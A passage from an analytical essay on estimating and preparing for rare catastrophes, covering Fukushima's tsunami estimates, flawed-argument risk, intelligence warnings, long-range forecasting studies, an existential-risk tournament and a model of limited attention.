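There are few estimates of the probability itself. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) cites a simplified model that gives a 15 percent chance of a partial collapse within a century. *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (2026) describes ten runs of a climate model, two of which ended in a sustained collapse. That suggests a probability of 20 percent, but so few runs are statistically compatible with anything from about 3 to 56 percent, even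 if the model is accurate. A planner can conclude little more than that the risk is too large to ignore.

Planners may learn late where a threshold lies, as coral reefs show. The National Oceanography Centre (2025), summarising that year's *Global Tipping Points Report*, puts the central estimate of the threshold for warm-water reefs at 1.2°C of warming, with a range from 1 to 1.5°C. Warming has already reached about 1.4°C, so the reefs are probably passing their threshold while scientists are still narrowing down its value. The Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets may tip just above 1.5°C, according to *Bleaching, Melting, Slowing* from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research.

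### The wave at Fukushima

As far as anyone knows, great earthquakes off north-east Japan did not become more likely between the 1960s and 2011, but estimates of them changed while the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant remained on the same site. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), based the original design height on the tsunami from the 1960 Chilean earthquake, which measured 3.122 metres locally. Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015) point out in *The Fukushima accident was preventable* that giving the figure to the nearest millimetre created a false sense of accuracy. TEPCO had also cut the natural bluff at the site from about 30 metres to 10, which made it easier to land equipment and pump in seawater.

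The pre-accident estimates come from the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014). Heights are in metres above the local reference sea level.

| Date | Source of the estimate | Height at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–1972 | Chilean tsunami of 1960 | 3.1 |
| 2002 | Method of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 |
| 2008 | Trial: magnitude 8.2 earthquake off Fukushima | 8.4–10.2, flooding to 13.7–15.7 |
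| 2008 | Trial: model of the tsunami of the year 869 | 8.7–9.2 |
| 2009 | The 2002 method with newer tide and seabed data | 6.1 |

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent waves about 13 metres high against the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and the water reached 15.5 metres. The flooding knocked out 12 of the 13 emergency diesel generators. Three reactors lost their cooling and melted down, and the operators had no adequate written instructions for such a loss of power.

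The warnings had come from several sources. In 2002 a government earthquake body concluded that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench. Geologists had found traces of the great Jogan tsunami of 869, and by 2001 some thought that such waves returned every 800 to 1,100 years. TEPCO's own researchers estimated in 2007 that, under their most conservative assumptions, a tsunami had roughly a 10 percent chance of testing or overrunning the defences within 50 years, according to a Reuters story quoted in Hot Air's *Japanese company knew tsunami could wreck nuke plant* (2011). That is about 1 in 475 a year, which is high for a plant where a flood could melt three reactors. Asia & Japan Watch's *TEPCO warned of big tsunami 4 days prior to March 11* reports that TEPCO told the regulator in writing, four days before the wave, that a tsunami could exceed 10 metres.

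TEPCO raised its seawater pumps in response to the approved method's estimates, first after the 2002 figure and again after the 2009 one. It took no such steps after the 2008 trials and asked for further studies, which the engineering society expected to take about three years. Company staff later told the National Research Council's committee that no magnitude 8 earthquake had occurred off Fukushima in recorded history, that the official bodies did not expect one, and that the source of the 869 tsunami was still uncertain.

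The lack of a great earthquake in the records is weak evidence that one cannot happen there. If the chance were 1 in 1,000 each year, four centuries of good records would contain none about 67 percent of the time. The official hazard map also relied on past earthquakes. It divided the sea floor into zones and set a maximum earthquake size for each from that zone's history. It did not allow for a rupture across several zones at once, which is what happened in 2011.

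Another power company chose differently up the coast at Onagawa. In 1968 its planning committee heard from local people and estimated a likely maximum tsunami of about 3 metres, close to TEPCO's figure. But the committee also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611, whose height at the site nobody knew, and set the ground level at 14.8 metres. In 2011 a wave of about 13 metres hit the plant, which shut down safely even though the earthquake had lowered the site by a metre.

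People still disagree about whether TEPCO should have foreseen the wave. The Japanese parliament's investigation commission, NAIIC, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster". In 2022, a district court ordered former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* reports that the Tokyo High Court reversed that order in June 2025 and held that a tsunami that high was not foreseeable.

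A court deciding whether to ruin individual executives has reason to demand firmer evidence than a planner deciding whether the chance justified cheap protection, which it probably did. The National Research Council's committee lists modest options, such as moving generators and batteries uphill or sealing doorways against water, but cautions that these might not have been enough.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

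TEPCO's 6.1 metres may have been a reasonable answer if its method's assumptions about earthquakes were right. The greater danger came from the possibility that they were wrong, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for including it. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

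A published risk estimate gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose a calculation puts that chance at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be one in ten thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million, which is about 100 times the calculated risk. If the catastrophe happened, there would be about a 99 percent chance that the calculation had been flawed. In their example, Ord and colleagues use one in a thousand for both the chance of a flaw and the risk if there is one, and arrive at about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure.

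Ord and colleagues offer some evidence that one in a thousand is not a pessimistic error rate. About one biomedical paper in 16,000 is retracted, but a statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 0.1 and 1 percent if every journal received equal scrutiny. Drug doses, where lives depend on simple arithmetic, are wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time. Neither kind of work closely resembles writing a physics safety report, so these rates are rough guides at best. Ord and colleagues suggest estimating separately whether the background theory, the model built from it and the arithmetic are adequate. At Fukushima the problem was which earthquakes the model allowed, which perfect arithmetic would not have fixed.

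In general, a calculation with an unnoticed flaw could overstate a risk as easily as understate it. But if the calculated risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower and could be much higher. For a calculated risk of 10 percent, a one-in-a-thousand chance of error makes hardly any difference.

A more worrying problem is that nobody can measure P(X | not A). In the thousand-to-one example, lowering it from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred million would reduce the flaw's contribution to a hundredth of the calculated risk. The formula therefore cannot provide a trustworthy new figure, but it can stop people from relying on very small ones. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist's remark that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, was below 10^-40. No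 human argument is nearly that reliable, so the remark is best read as a claim that the disaster is impossible if the physics is right. A second, independent argument would add far more reassurance than a smaller probability, because both arguments would have to fail together.

### Two ports and one guard

Unlike tsunamis, attackers can change their targets in response to what defenders learn. This makes base rates, the frequencies of past events in comparable cases, a less reliable guide to future attacks.

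Suppose a country has two equally valuable ports and one guard, and an attack succeeds only at the unguarded port. If the guard always stands at port A, the attackers will notice and succeed every time at port B. If the guard tosses a coin each morning to choose a port and keeps the result secret, an attack on either port has a 50 percent chance of success. Alternating between the ports would gain nothing, because anyone who watched for a few days would learn the pattern.

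Suppose an analyst counts past attacks under the first arrangement, with the guard at port A. All of them were at port B, so the base rate suggests moving the guard there. Once the guard moves, the attacks move to A. The old count reflected where the guard was absent and contained no information about how the attackers would respond to a change.

If the ports differ in value, the guard should be at the richer one more often, but not always. Suppose port A is worth 3, port B is worth 1, and the guard is at A with probability q. Attackers can then expect to gain 3(1 − q) from A and q from B. These are equal when q is three-quarters, and the expected loss is then 0.75 at either port. The loss would be 1 if the guard were always at A and 3 if always at B. Los Angeles airport police adopted a version of this idea in 2007 for placing checkpoints and dog patrols, using software that Pita, Jain and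 colleagues describe in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (2008).

The example depends on knowing what the attackers want and what they can do. A real government has thousands of ports, and new kinds of attack can appear that nobody has listed. Even so, an unpredictable guard can be useful without an estimate of how often attacks will come.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Attackers who react to defences also make it hard to judge the accuracy of warnings. Suppose analysts warn of ten attacks, and six of them are real plans. The government responds to every warning, and four of the six groups see the extra guards and give up. The other two attack. The record now contains ten warnings and two attacks, so the analysts appear to have been right 20 percent of the time, although 60 percent of their warnings identified real plans.

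A government can just as easily make the opposite mistake and credit its warnings for every quiet month, including months when nobody was planning an attack. From the record of attacks alone, investigators cannot tell those months from the ones when a warning prevented an attack. They would need the other side's plans, which they may get years later or never.

In May 1973, Israel called up reserves as Egyptian forces gathered near the Suez Canal, and no attack came. The mobilisation was expensive, and the chief of military intelligence, who had doubted that war was coming, seemed to have been right. But Israel would have seen the same outcome if Egypt had been about to attack and then drawn back. When Egypt and Syria gathered their forces again that autumn, Israel's leaders delayed full mobilisation until the day the war began.

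### Pearl Harbor and 11 September

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter gave the classic account of a failed warning in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She called evidence that pointed to the coming attack "signals" and evidence that was irrelevant or pointed elsewhere "noise". American codebreakers were reading Japan's main diplomatic cipher before the attack of 7 December 1941. One intercepted message asked the Japanese consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships were in each. The message looks like a target list in hindsight, but at the time Japan was also collecting reports on ships at other ports, and many signs pointed to an attack in South-East Asia.

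Those signs were correct. On 27 November 1941 the US Navy warned its commanders of war and named the Philippines, Thailand, Malaya and Borneo as possible targets. Japan attacked all four within days of its attack on Pearl Harbor, and most of them within hours. In Hawaii the Army's commander had prepared for sabotage and parked his aircraft close together so that guards could watch them, which made them easier to bomb. The Navy had put out no torpedo nets, partly because it thought the harbour too shallow for torpedoes dropped from aircraft. Japanese engineers had solved this problem by fitting their torpedoes with wooden fins that kept them from diving too deep.

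In *The Intelligence Failure of Pearl Harbor* (1991), David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, disputed the emphasis on noise. He argued that no intercept mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor, so the Americans were short of signals and better analysis could not have saved them. The consulate message makes this claim a little too strong, but Kahn seems right that nothing the Americans held would have singled out Hawaii with any confidence. If signals were scarce, the Americans needed better spying rather than better sorting of the intelligence they had.

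The Japanese fleet bound for Pearl Harbor had orders to turn back if the Americans found it early enough. If a patrol plane had spotted it in time and the fleet had gone home, American officials might never have learned that the sighting had prevented an imminent attack.

The official report on the attacks of 11 September 2001, *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), identified failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management, and called the failure of imagination the most important. American officials had already discussed attacks that used aircraft as weapons, and hijackers had apparently meant to crash an Air France jet in Paris in 1994. But the CIA's counterterrorism centre had not worked out how such an attack might proceed or what early signs it would leave, such as suspected extremists learning to fly large jets. The commission wanted agencies to make this kind of analysis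 routine.

The September 11 attackers also exploited defences that were predictable because they were designed around earlier attacks. Airline screening concentrated on bombs in the luggage of passengers who did not board. A computer system picked out more than half of the 19 hijackers for extra attention, but the airlines' only response was to keep their checked bags off the aircraft until they had boarded. Airlines had trained crews to cooperate with hijackers, because past hijackers had usually wanted to negotiate.

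The advantage did not last long. Passengers on the fourth aircraft learned by telephone what had happened to the others and fought back, and it crashed in Pennsylvania 77 minutes after the first impact in New York. Any estimate of the risk of a similar hijacking now has to account for passengers who would resist and for stronger cockpit doors. The 2001 attacks are therefore a poor basis for estimating that risk, just as earlier hijackings were a poor basis for estimating the risk of the 2001 attacks.

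In August 2001 the authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had aroused suspicion at a flight school. The commission also thought that publicity about his arrest and a possible hijacking threat might have derailed the plot. If it had, many people would have remembered the warning as a false alarm.

### Whether reform can prevent surprise

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the American political scientist Richard Betts argued that intelligence failures are inevitable. He thought the leaders who use information caused the worst mistakes more often than the people who collect it, and he saw drawbacks in every standard cure. Analysts who always report the worst case raise so many alarms that leaders stop listening. When an official is assigned to argue against the majority, the objections soon become a ritual that others ignore. Betts accepted that reform could bring small gains, but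 also recommended what he called "tolerance for disaster".

Amy Zegart, another American political scientist, put much more weight on organisation in *Spying Blind* (2007). She counted 340 recommendations for improving American intelligence in studies from the decade before the 2001 attacks, and found that 268 had led to no action. This is strong evidence that nobody had properly tried reform. She also identified 23 occasions on which the CIA or the FBI might have disrupted the plot. These are weaker evidence against the agencies, because she picked them out knowing the details of the plot. A fair test would also include the similar leads that would have gone nowhere.

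Some arithmetic shows how both could be right. Suppose an attack is in preparation in one week out of a thousand, or about once in nineteen years. A warning system catches 90 percent of real cases and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the other weeks. Over a thousand weeks, leaders will hear about 50 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 true ones. Suppose a reform then halves both error rates, which would be an extraordinary achievement. The system now catches 95 percent of attacks and raises about 25 false alarms. This is clearly better, but only one alarm in 27 is real, and a leader who has sat through two dozen false alarms may still ignore a real one. Attackers will also try to make their preparations look like an ordinary week.

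In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl studied intelligence successes as well as failures. He concluded that general warnings rarely move leaders to act, however many there are. Prevention needs precise information about a particular attack and leaders willing to receive it. Before the Battle of Midway in June 1942, for example, American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant the island of Midway, so the garrison there radioed a false report that its water plant had broken down. A Japanese message soon mentioned that AF was short of water. The US Navy could then position its carriers to meet the attack, and Japan did not know it had lost the advantage of surprise.

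Dahl's argument gives more reason for hope about attacks in the coming weeks than in the coming decades. Nobody can intercept orders for an attack that has not yet been planned. Betts's advice is more useful over decades, because a government can prepare to limit the damage from attacks it fails to foresee. For example, it can spread out its aircraft or keep spare generators on high ground without knowing who will attack or when.

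## How forecast accuracy falls over ten and twenty-five years

Testing Keynes's claim about distant wars means keeping people's forecasts for decades and then scoring them, and hardly anyone has done it.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser looked at older forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts of ten years or more, but he learned little from them. Some were vague, such as a 1964 forecast that predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without defining "reliable". Others were precise, such as a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 (it reached about 370). But forecasters rarely gave a probability, so nobody can tell whether a miss was a blunder or a risk they had allowed for. They also usually didn't record what a naive guess would have been,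 so it is hard to know whether a correct forecast took any skill.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability f and the outcome x, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

(f − x)²

Lower is better. Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not, and someone who always says 50 percent always scores 0.25. If the true chance is p, the expected score is

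p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Even a perfect forecaster incurs the p(1 − p) part of the penalty, because nobody can predict the outcome of a chance event. The rest of the penalty is zero only when f equals p, so forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe.

A low score can still be unimpressive when events are rare. If 20 percent of the listed events happen, the "no change" forecast, which gives every event a probability of zero, scores 0.20, better than the coin-tosser's 0.25. Giving every event the base rate of 20 percent scores 0.16, but this is a demanding standard because nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

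### Nuclear weapons and borders, 1988 to 2022

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking experts to predict political events. He reported on more than 80,000 forecasts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Specialists struggled to beat well-educated people from other fields or simple extrapolation from base rates. Accuracy fell as the dates grew more distant, but most of the forecasts covered five years or less. The book did not show that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, although it became famous for that idea.

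Tetlock had also asked some people to forecast 10 and 25 years ahead, without much hope of finding any skill. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored those forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), after the last ones came due in 2022. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. All of them judged how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 participants also judged the likelihood of 40 possible border changes and secessions.

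India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Nine of the 40 borders in the study changed, including those of Sudan and Ukraine. The researchers had picked topics that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right, and had left out countries that were too easy to forecast, such as Iceland.

| Average Brier score | No change | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
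|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Across all three periods, the nuclear experts' average score was 0.034 and the non-experts' was 0.057, where lower is better. On borders, the experts averaged 0.097, slightly worse than the non-experts' 0.092, but the gap could easily be chance. Over 25 years, the nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72 percent to the countries that went nuclear and 9 percent to those that did not. Border experts gave 37 percent to the borders that changed and 14 percent to the rest.

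Scores get worse with distance partly because more happens in 25 years than in five. But the base-rate yardstick rose by the same 0.08 on both topics, so it cannot explain why the forecasters' error grew 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons. The border forecasters' error was about a third below the yardstick after ten years but only about an eighth below it after 25, while the nuclear experts' error after 25 years was half the yardstick.

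The sample included only four nuclear experts in 1988 and eleven in 1997, who qualified by their own description of their work. The test that finds their advantage statistically significant compares 126 pairs of scores, but this overstates the sample, because the pairs come from 42 questions, each counted at three horizons, and most of the countries appear in both years. In a follow-up paper, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues calculate that a government acting whenever the experts' five-year forecast reached 30 percent would have caught 82 percent of nuclear cases, with a 4 percent false alarm rate. The only case within five years was Pakistan, so the 82 percent means that nine of eleven experts gave that one country at least a 30 percent chance.

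The forecasters also had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, at a rate of roughly one country a minute. Anyone who thought the chance was 3 percent had to write zero, and 65 percent of all the answers were zero. This rounding barely affects the Brier score, but it discards the differences between small probabilities, which matter most for rare catastrophes. Averages of several people's forecasts were more accurate than the typical individual's, because averaging cancelled some of the noise, and the improvement was largest at 25 years.

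### Why expertise helped with bombs and not with borders

The political scientist Daniel Treisman, in a published comment, suggested that expertise helps when causes are regular enough to learn but not so regular that everyone knows them. Building a bomb takes a fairly well-defined set of steps, while borders change for many unrelated reasons. The political scientist Etel Solingen thought non-experts had assumed that any capable state with dangerous neighbours would eventually want nuclear weapons. The forecasts partly fit her explanation. Non-experts gave Japan and South Korea each a 10 percent chance of acquiring nuclear weapons within 25 years, compared with the experts' 5 percent, and gave Saudi Arabia 14 percent, compared with the experts' 6. But the experts gave Germany and Iran a slightly higher chance than the non-experts did.

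A third commentator, Poast, questioned whether yes-or-no forecasts are the right thing to score in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* (2023). He cites John Mearsheimer, who predicted in 1990 that Europe would return to instability if NATO dissolved. NATO expanded, and Poast therefore thinks the forecast was quite accurate. That seems too generous, because NATO never dissolved and the forecast remains untested. But Poast is right that a planner can do more with "likely if the alliance breaks up" than with a bare percentage, since a government may be able to influence whether the alliance breaks up.

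Tetlock and colleagues also tested how much the results depended on luck by rescoring the forecasts against outcomes that nearly happened. If Iran had acquired nuclear weapons by 2022, the experts' advantage would have been slightly larger, because they had put the probability at 52 percent and non-experts had put it at 46. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had then acquired them too, the advantage would have shrunk but not disappeared. If Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan had seceded, both groups' scores on border changes would have been slightly worse, still with no clear difference between them.

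### Radical sceptics and moderate meliorists

Tetlock and colleagues describe two views of long-range forecasting. Radical sceptics hold that small accidents send history down different paths, so any apparent skill over decades is luck. Moderate meliorists expect some events to be predictable, with accuracy falling over longer periods at rates that vary by topic. The nuclear results favour the meliorists, while the border results are closer to what the sceptics expect.

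The sceptics' best objection is that the researchers chose the questions rather than drawing them at random from all those that matter to planners, and the period contained no great-power war. Sceptics can also point out that some questions were easy, since any newspaper reader could dismiss Sweden as a future nuclear power. Meliorists can reply that the experts kept their advantage when the researchers counted only the three countries that acquired nuclear weapons. No such check can show whether the same skill would appear on another topic or in another quarter-century.

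Tetlock and colleagues want sceptics and meliorists to state their predictions in advance, so that neither camp can explain away every result. Sceptics might predict no expert advantage beyond five years, give or take 0.1 on a standard scale, while meliorists might predict an advantage of 0.2, give or take 0.15. The measured expert advantage of 0.4 on nuclear questions would then differ from the sceptics' prediction by four times their margin, and from the meliorists' by about 1.3 times theirs.

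They also fitted a curve to the scores and extended it. On that curve, border forecasts become no better than always saying 50 percent soon after fifty years, while the nuclear experts' forecasts stay better than that for a century. Scores at only three horizons are weak support for extending a curve to a hundred years. Beating the 50 percent guess is also easy when events are rare, since always forecasting "no change" usually does so too.

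### Shorter horizons

Conflict early-warning systems forecast far less than 25 years ahead. Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo run the Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS), which produces monthly forecasts of conflict deaths up to 36 months ahead. Such models are good at identifying where fighting will continue, because recent fighting is the best predictor of more fighting. They are much worse at predicting sudden escalation or the outbreak of war in a peaceful country, which governments would most like to know about.

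Tests of AI forecasters cover similarly short periods. *ForecastBench* (2024) uses 200 questions to compare language models with 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that matched the superforecasters. On 1,610 harder questions, the system did slightly worse than the consensus of a prediction market, though combining its forecasts with the market's was more accurate than using the market alone. ForecastBench began in 2024, so by the end of 2026 it could only have scored live forecasts made up to about two and a half years ahead.

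### A tournament about catastrophe

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as nuclear war, pandemics, climate and AI made forecasts and debated them in teams. They could earn money for accuracy and for persuading others.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives the median estimates for all causes combined, and Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives those for AI alone. The specialists in the AI rows are the tournament's AI experts.

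| Chance by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups were closest on nuclear war. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4 percent, nearly twice their figure for AI. Few participants changed their minds over four months of argument. The specialists may not represent their fields, because 42 percent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about such risks, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. About half of the specialists also dropped out.

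By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports no significant difference in accuracy between the superforecasters and the specialists. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individuals in both failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but there was only weak evidence that it beat "no change" and none that it beat the trend.

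That need not conflict with the nuclear experts' success, because they did not beat a "no change" forecast over five years either. They began to beat it at ten years, once enough had changed to make it less accurate. The tournament's first questions were resolved within three years, and many concerned unlikely events or slow trends.

When past trends did not continue, the forecasters underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

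Accuracy on these early questions has not yet shown whose estimates for 2100 deserve more trust, though the organisers had hoped it would. People who scored well were about as worried about the century's risks as people who scored badly, with every correlation close to zero. Because there were 38 questions and scores were similar, the analysis could have missed a modest link. The results so far don't help a planner choose between the 20 percent and 9 percent estimates.

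### Why scores cannot sort forecasters of rare events

The outcome in 2100 would also be weak evidence about which group forecast better. If no catastrophe happens by then, the result will favour the superforecasters' estimate of 9 percent over the specialists' 20 percent by only about 1.1 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the specialists' estimate by 2.2 to 1.

The trouble is worse for smaller probabilities. Suppose the true chance of an event is 1 percent, and one forecaster says 1 percent while another says 0.1 percent. The accurate forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.0099. The other's is worse by (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008, so understating the danger tenfold worsens the expected score by less than 1 percent. On any single question, the forecaster who understated it has a 99 percent chance of scoring better.

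With 100 independent questions of this kind, there is a 37 percent chance that none of the events happens and the wrong forecaster gets the better score. The expected gap between the two forecasters' scores would be twice its random error only after about 2,000 questions, and no one has that many independent questions about possible world wars.

Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such events. The penalty is −ln f if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it does not, so it is very large when a forecaster gives a tiny probability to something that then happens. In the same example, understating the danger makes the expected score about 25 percent worse, which gives forecasters a much stronger reason to be careful with small numbers. But it would still take about 1,100 questions to separate the two people to the same standard, because neither rule can make up for events that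 have not happened.

In the 1997 forecasts, nuclear experts put the chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years at 5 percent on average, and non-experts put it at 13 percent. Nobody used one, and the experts scored better, 0.01 against 0.06 over the 10- and 25-year questions together. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73. People who thought nuclear deterrence was robust also scored better than people who thought it was fragile, but they would have done so over those years whether deterrence was robust or the world was lucky.

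The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than the evidence does. When the institute asked members of the public about human extinction, those who answered in odds, such as 1 in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. Specialists and superforecasters are probably less affected by the wording, but when the institute announced its results, nobody had tested how much less.

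### Adding up the years

A forecaster with a sound estimate for the next five years still has to extend it to 25. If the risk is constant, the cumulative-risk formula turns 20 percent over five years into 36 percent over ten and 67 percent over 25. Some people instead add the five-year risks, which gives 40 and then 100 percent, while others barely change their first figure. In Tetlock's study, the answers for later years were closer to the formula than to simple addition, and the nuclear experts came closest to the formula. But most people who began at 10 percent or more gave later estimates below the formula's results.

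This could be anchoring, the habit of staying too close to a first number, or a reasonable belief that the risk falls with time, since a country that has not built a bomb in five years may have decided against it. Tetlock and colleagues doubt that the second explanation applies to 1997–2022, but the border data make it look more plausible than these researchers allow. Ten percent of the listed borders changed within five years, which at a constant rate would mean 41 percent within 25. The actual figure was 23 percent, perhaps because the most fragile borders changed early, so a forecaster who kept the estimate at 10 percent would have been closer than one who compounded it.

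Group averages can also make forecasters look more inconsistent than they are. The non-experts' average estimate of a 13 percent chance of nuclear use within ten years would compound to 75 percent over a century, but their average answer for a century was 42 percent. Most of the shortfall could come from disagreement within the group. If half of them had said zero and half 26 percent for ten years, and everyone had compounded perfectly, the average for the century would have been about 48 percent. Compounding the average of two possible flood rates overstates the risk to a coastal town for the same reason.

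### Little reward for being right about 2100

Forecasters have little to gain from being right about the distant future. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known long-range studies had ever gone back to check them. Tetlock's forecasters were anonymous and had to wait 25 years for the results, longer than many careers.

Rewards that arrive at an uncertain time can also distort forecasts. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, studied questions that are scored as soon as the event happens. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20 percent chance that a war starts this year and a further 10 percent chance that it starts next year. If the forecaster values points this year one and a half times as much as points next year, the most rewarding answer to "Will it start within two years?" is 36 percent, although the honest answer is 30 percent.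 The higher answer is more rewarding because a war this year would bring the score forward to when the forecaster values points more.

Forecasts on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, fit the theory. When forecasters gave events with a fixed date, such as elections, a 25 percent chance, 23.2 percent of them happened. Of the events that could happen at any time, 17.1 percent did. The gap remained after Hoga and Lehmann balanced the topics and compared each forecaster's own predictions across the two types of event. They attribute it to impatience, but people may also overestimate how often dramatic events happen, and balancing the topics would not remove that bias.

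For questions beyond 2030, the tournament's organisers paid participants for predicting each other's answers. This allowed them to reward people within months, but it also rewarded knowing the group. Superforecasters did better only because they predicted other superforecasters well, and Hadshar notes that they are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. Participants who predicted others' answers well gave lower estimates of catastrophe, but this supports those estimates only if people who are better at predicting others' opinions are also better at predicting the future.

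The tournament's results could also be explained by bounded rationality. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that if participants had weighed evidence impartially, their forecasts should have converged over four months of discussion. The lack of convergence is less puzzling if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, and did so more freely when they were less likely to be embarrassed by the result. The participants most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the near future, when their forecasts would soon be checked.

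## Why limited attention leaves rare events unprepared for

A sound forecast protects nobody until someone works out what to do about it. A power company may accept that a reactor has a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing all electricity in a given year, but it still needs a contingency plan for the outage. The engineers who write the plan have to take time away from the pumps, inspections and staff rotas they deal with every week.

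In *Inattention to Rare Events*, Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2011) work out how a planner with limited attention should divide it between normal times and a rare event. Unlike Simon's satisficer, their planner uses its attention optimally, but is still badly prepared for disaster. In the published version, *Lack of preparation for rare events* (2018), they describe such people as "consciously unprepared".

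### Dividing a fixed amount of thought

The planner writes instructions today for two possible states of the world tomorrow. By then there will be no time to think, so the staff will simply follow the instructions. Each state has one best action, such as opening a valve by a certain amount. The planner knows the odds of each state but is unsure of the best actions. All the information needed to find them already exists, and the planner lacks only the capacity to absorb it.

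A wrong action causes a loss equal to c times the square of the gap between the planned action and the best one, where c measures how harmful errors are. The planner does best by choosing the average of the possible answers. The expected loss is then c × U, where U is the variance (the spread of the possible answers) that remains after thinking.

Maćkowiak and Wiederholt measure thought in bits. Each bit spent on a state halves the typical error in the plan for it, which cuts the variance to a quarter. If the variance before thinking is V, then k bits of thought leave

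U = V × 2^(−2k)

The planner has K bits in total. With r for the rare event and n for normal times, the task is to choose kᵣ and kₙ, which add up to K, so as to minimise the average loss:

pᵣcᵣUᵣ + pₙcₙUₙ

A little more thought about a state removes a fixed proportion of the loss that remains there. It is therefore worth most in the state with the larger probability-weighted loss, and the planner should keep moving attention towards that state until the two are equal:

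pᵣcᵣUᵣ = pₙcₙUₙ

Dividing both sides shows that the expected loss in the rare event, cᵣUᵣ, is larger than the loss in normal times by the factor pₙ/pᵣ. For a 1-in-1,000 event that factor is 999. Substituting the formula for U gives the attention that the rare event receives:

kᵣ = K/2 + ¼ log₂(pᵣcᵣVᵣ / pₙcₙVₙ)

If the answer is negative, the planner gives the rare event no thought. The table shows this calculation for a 1-in-1,000 event, assuming a starting variance of 1 in both states and a loss of 1 unit from an error in normal times.

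| Total capacity | Cost of an error in the rare event | Bits for the rare event | Expected loss in normal times | Expected loss in the rare event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 1 | 0 | 0.0039 | 1 |
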